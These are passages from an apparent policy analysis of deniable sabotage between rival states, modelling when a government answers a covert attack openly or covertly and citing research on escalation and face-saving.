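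An open reply becomes better than a covert one when q, the chance of public blame, exceeds 1 divided by D. For the faults, D is at most 3.2, so a covert reply stays better until q passes 0.31, just above the highest American estimate. For the fire, an American president would nearly always reply openly, because too many people would still blame the rival after its denial. He could also reply covertly and leak it to the newspapers, as happened after Iran shot down the American drone in 2019, and get some of the benefits of both.

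Sukin and Hedgecock argue that deniable attacks are likely to draw smaller responses because governments usually escalate only a few steps at a time. A reply one step above an obscure fault is much milder than a reply one step above a missile strike, even though both count as escalation. They also cite research by Yehonatan Abramson and Gil Baram on cyber intrusions in the Gulf, where governments looked for ways to save face even when they were confident who had attacked them.

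Delay also helps, because without a public deadline leaders can check the attribution, repeat the spoiled run and find out whether the setback was as bad as they feared. If the project recovers, B may fall back towards 6. But waiting is too risky for a leader who thinks his rival will finish first within months. He could also prepare a larger attack in secret, without having to explain publicly what it would achieve.
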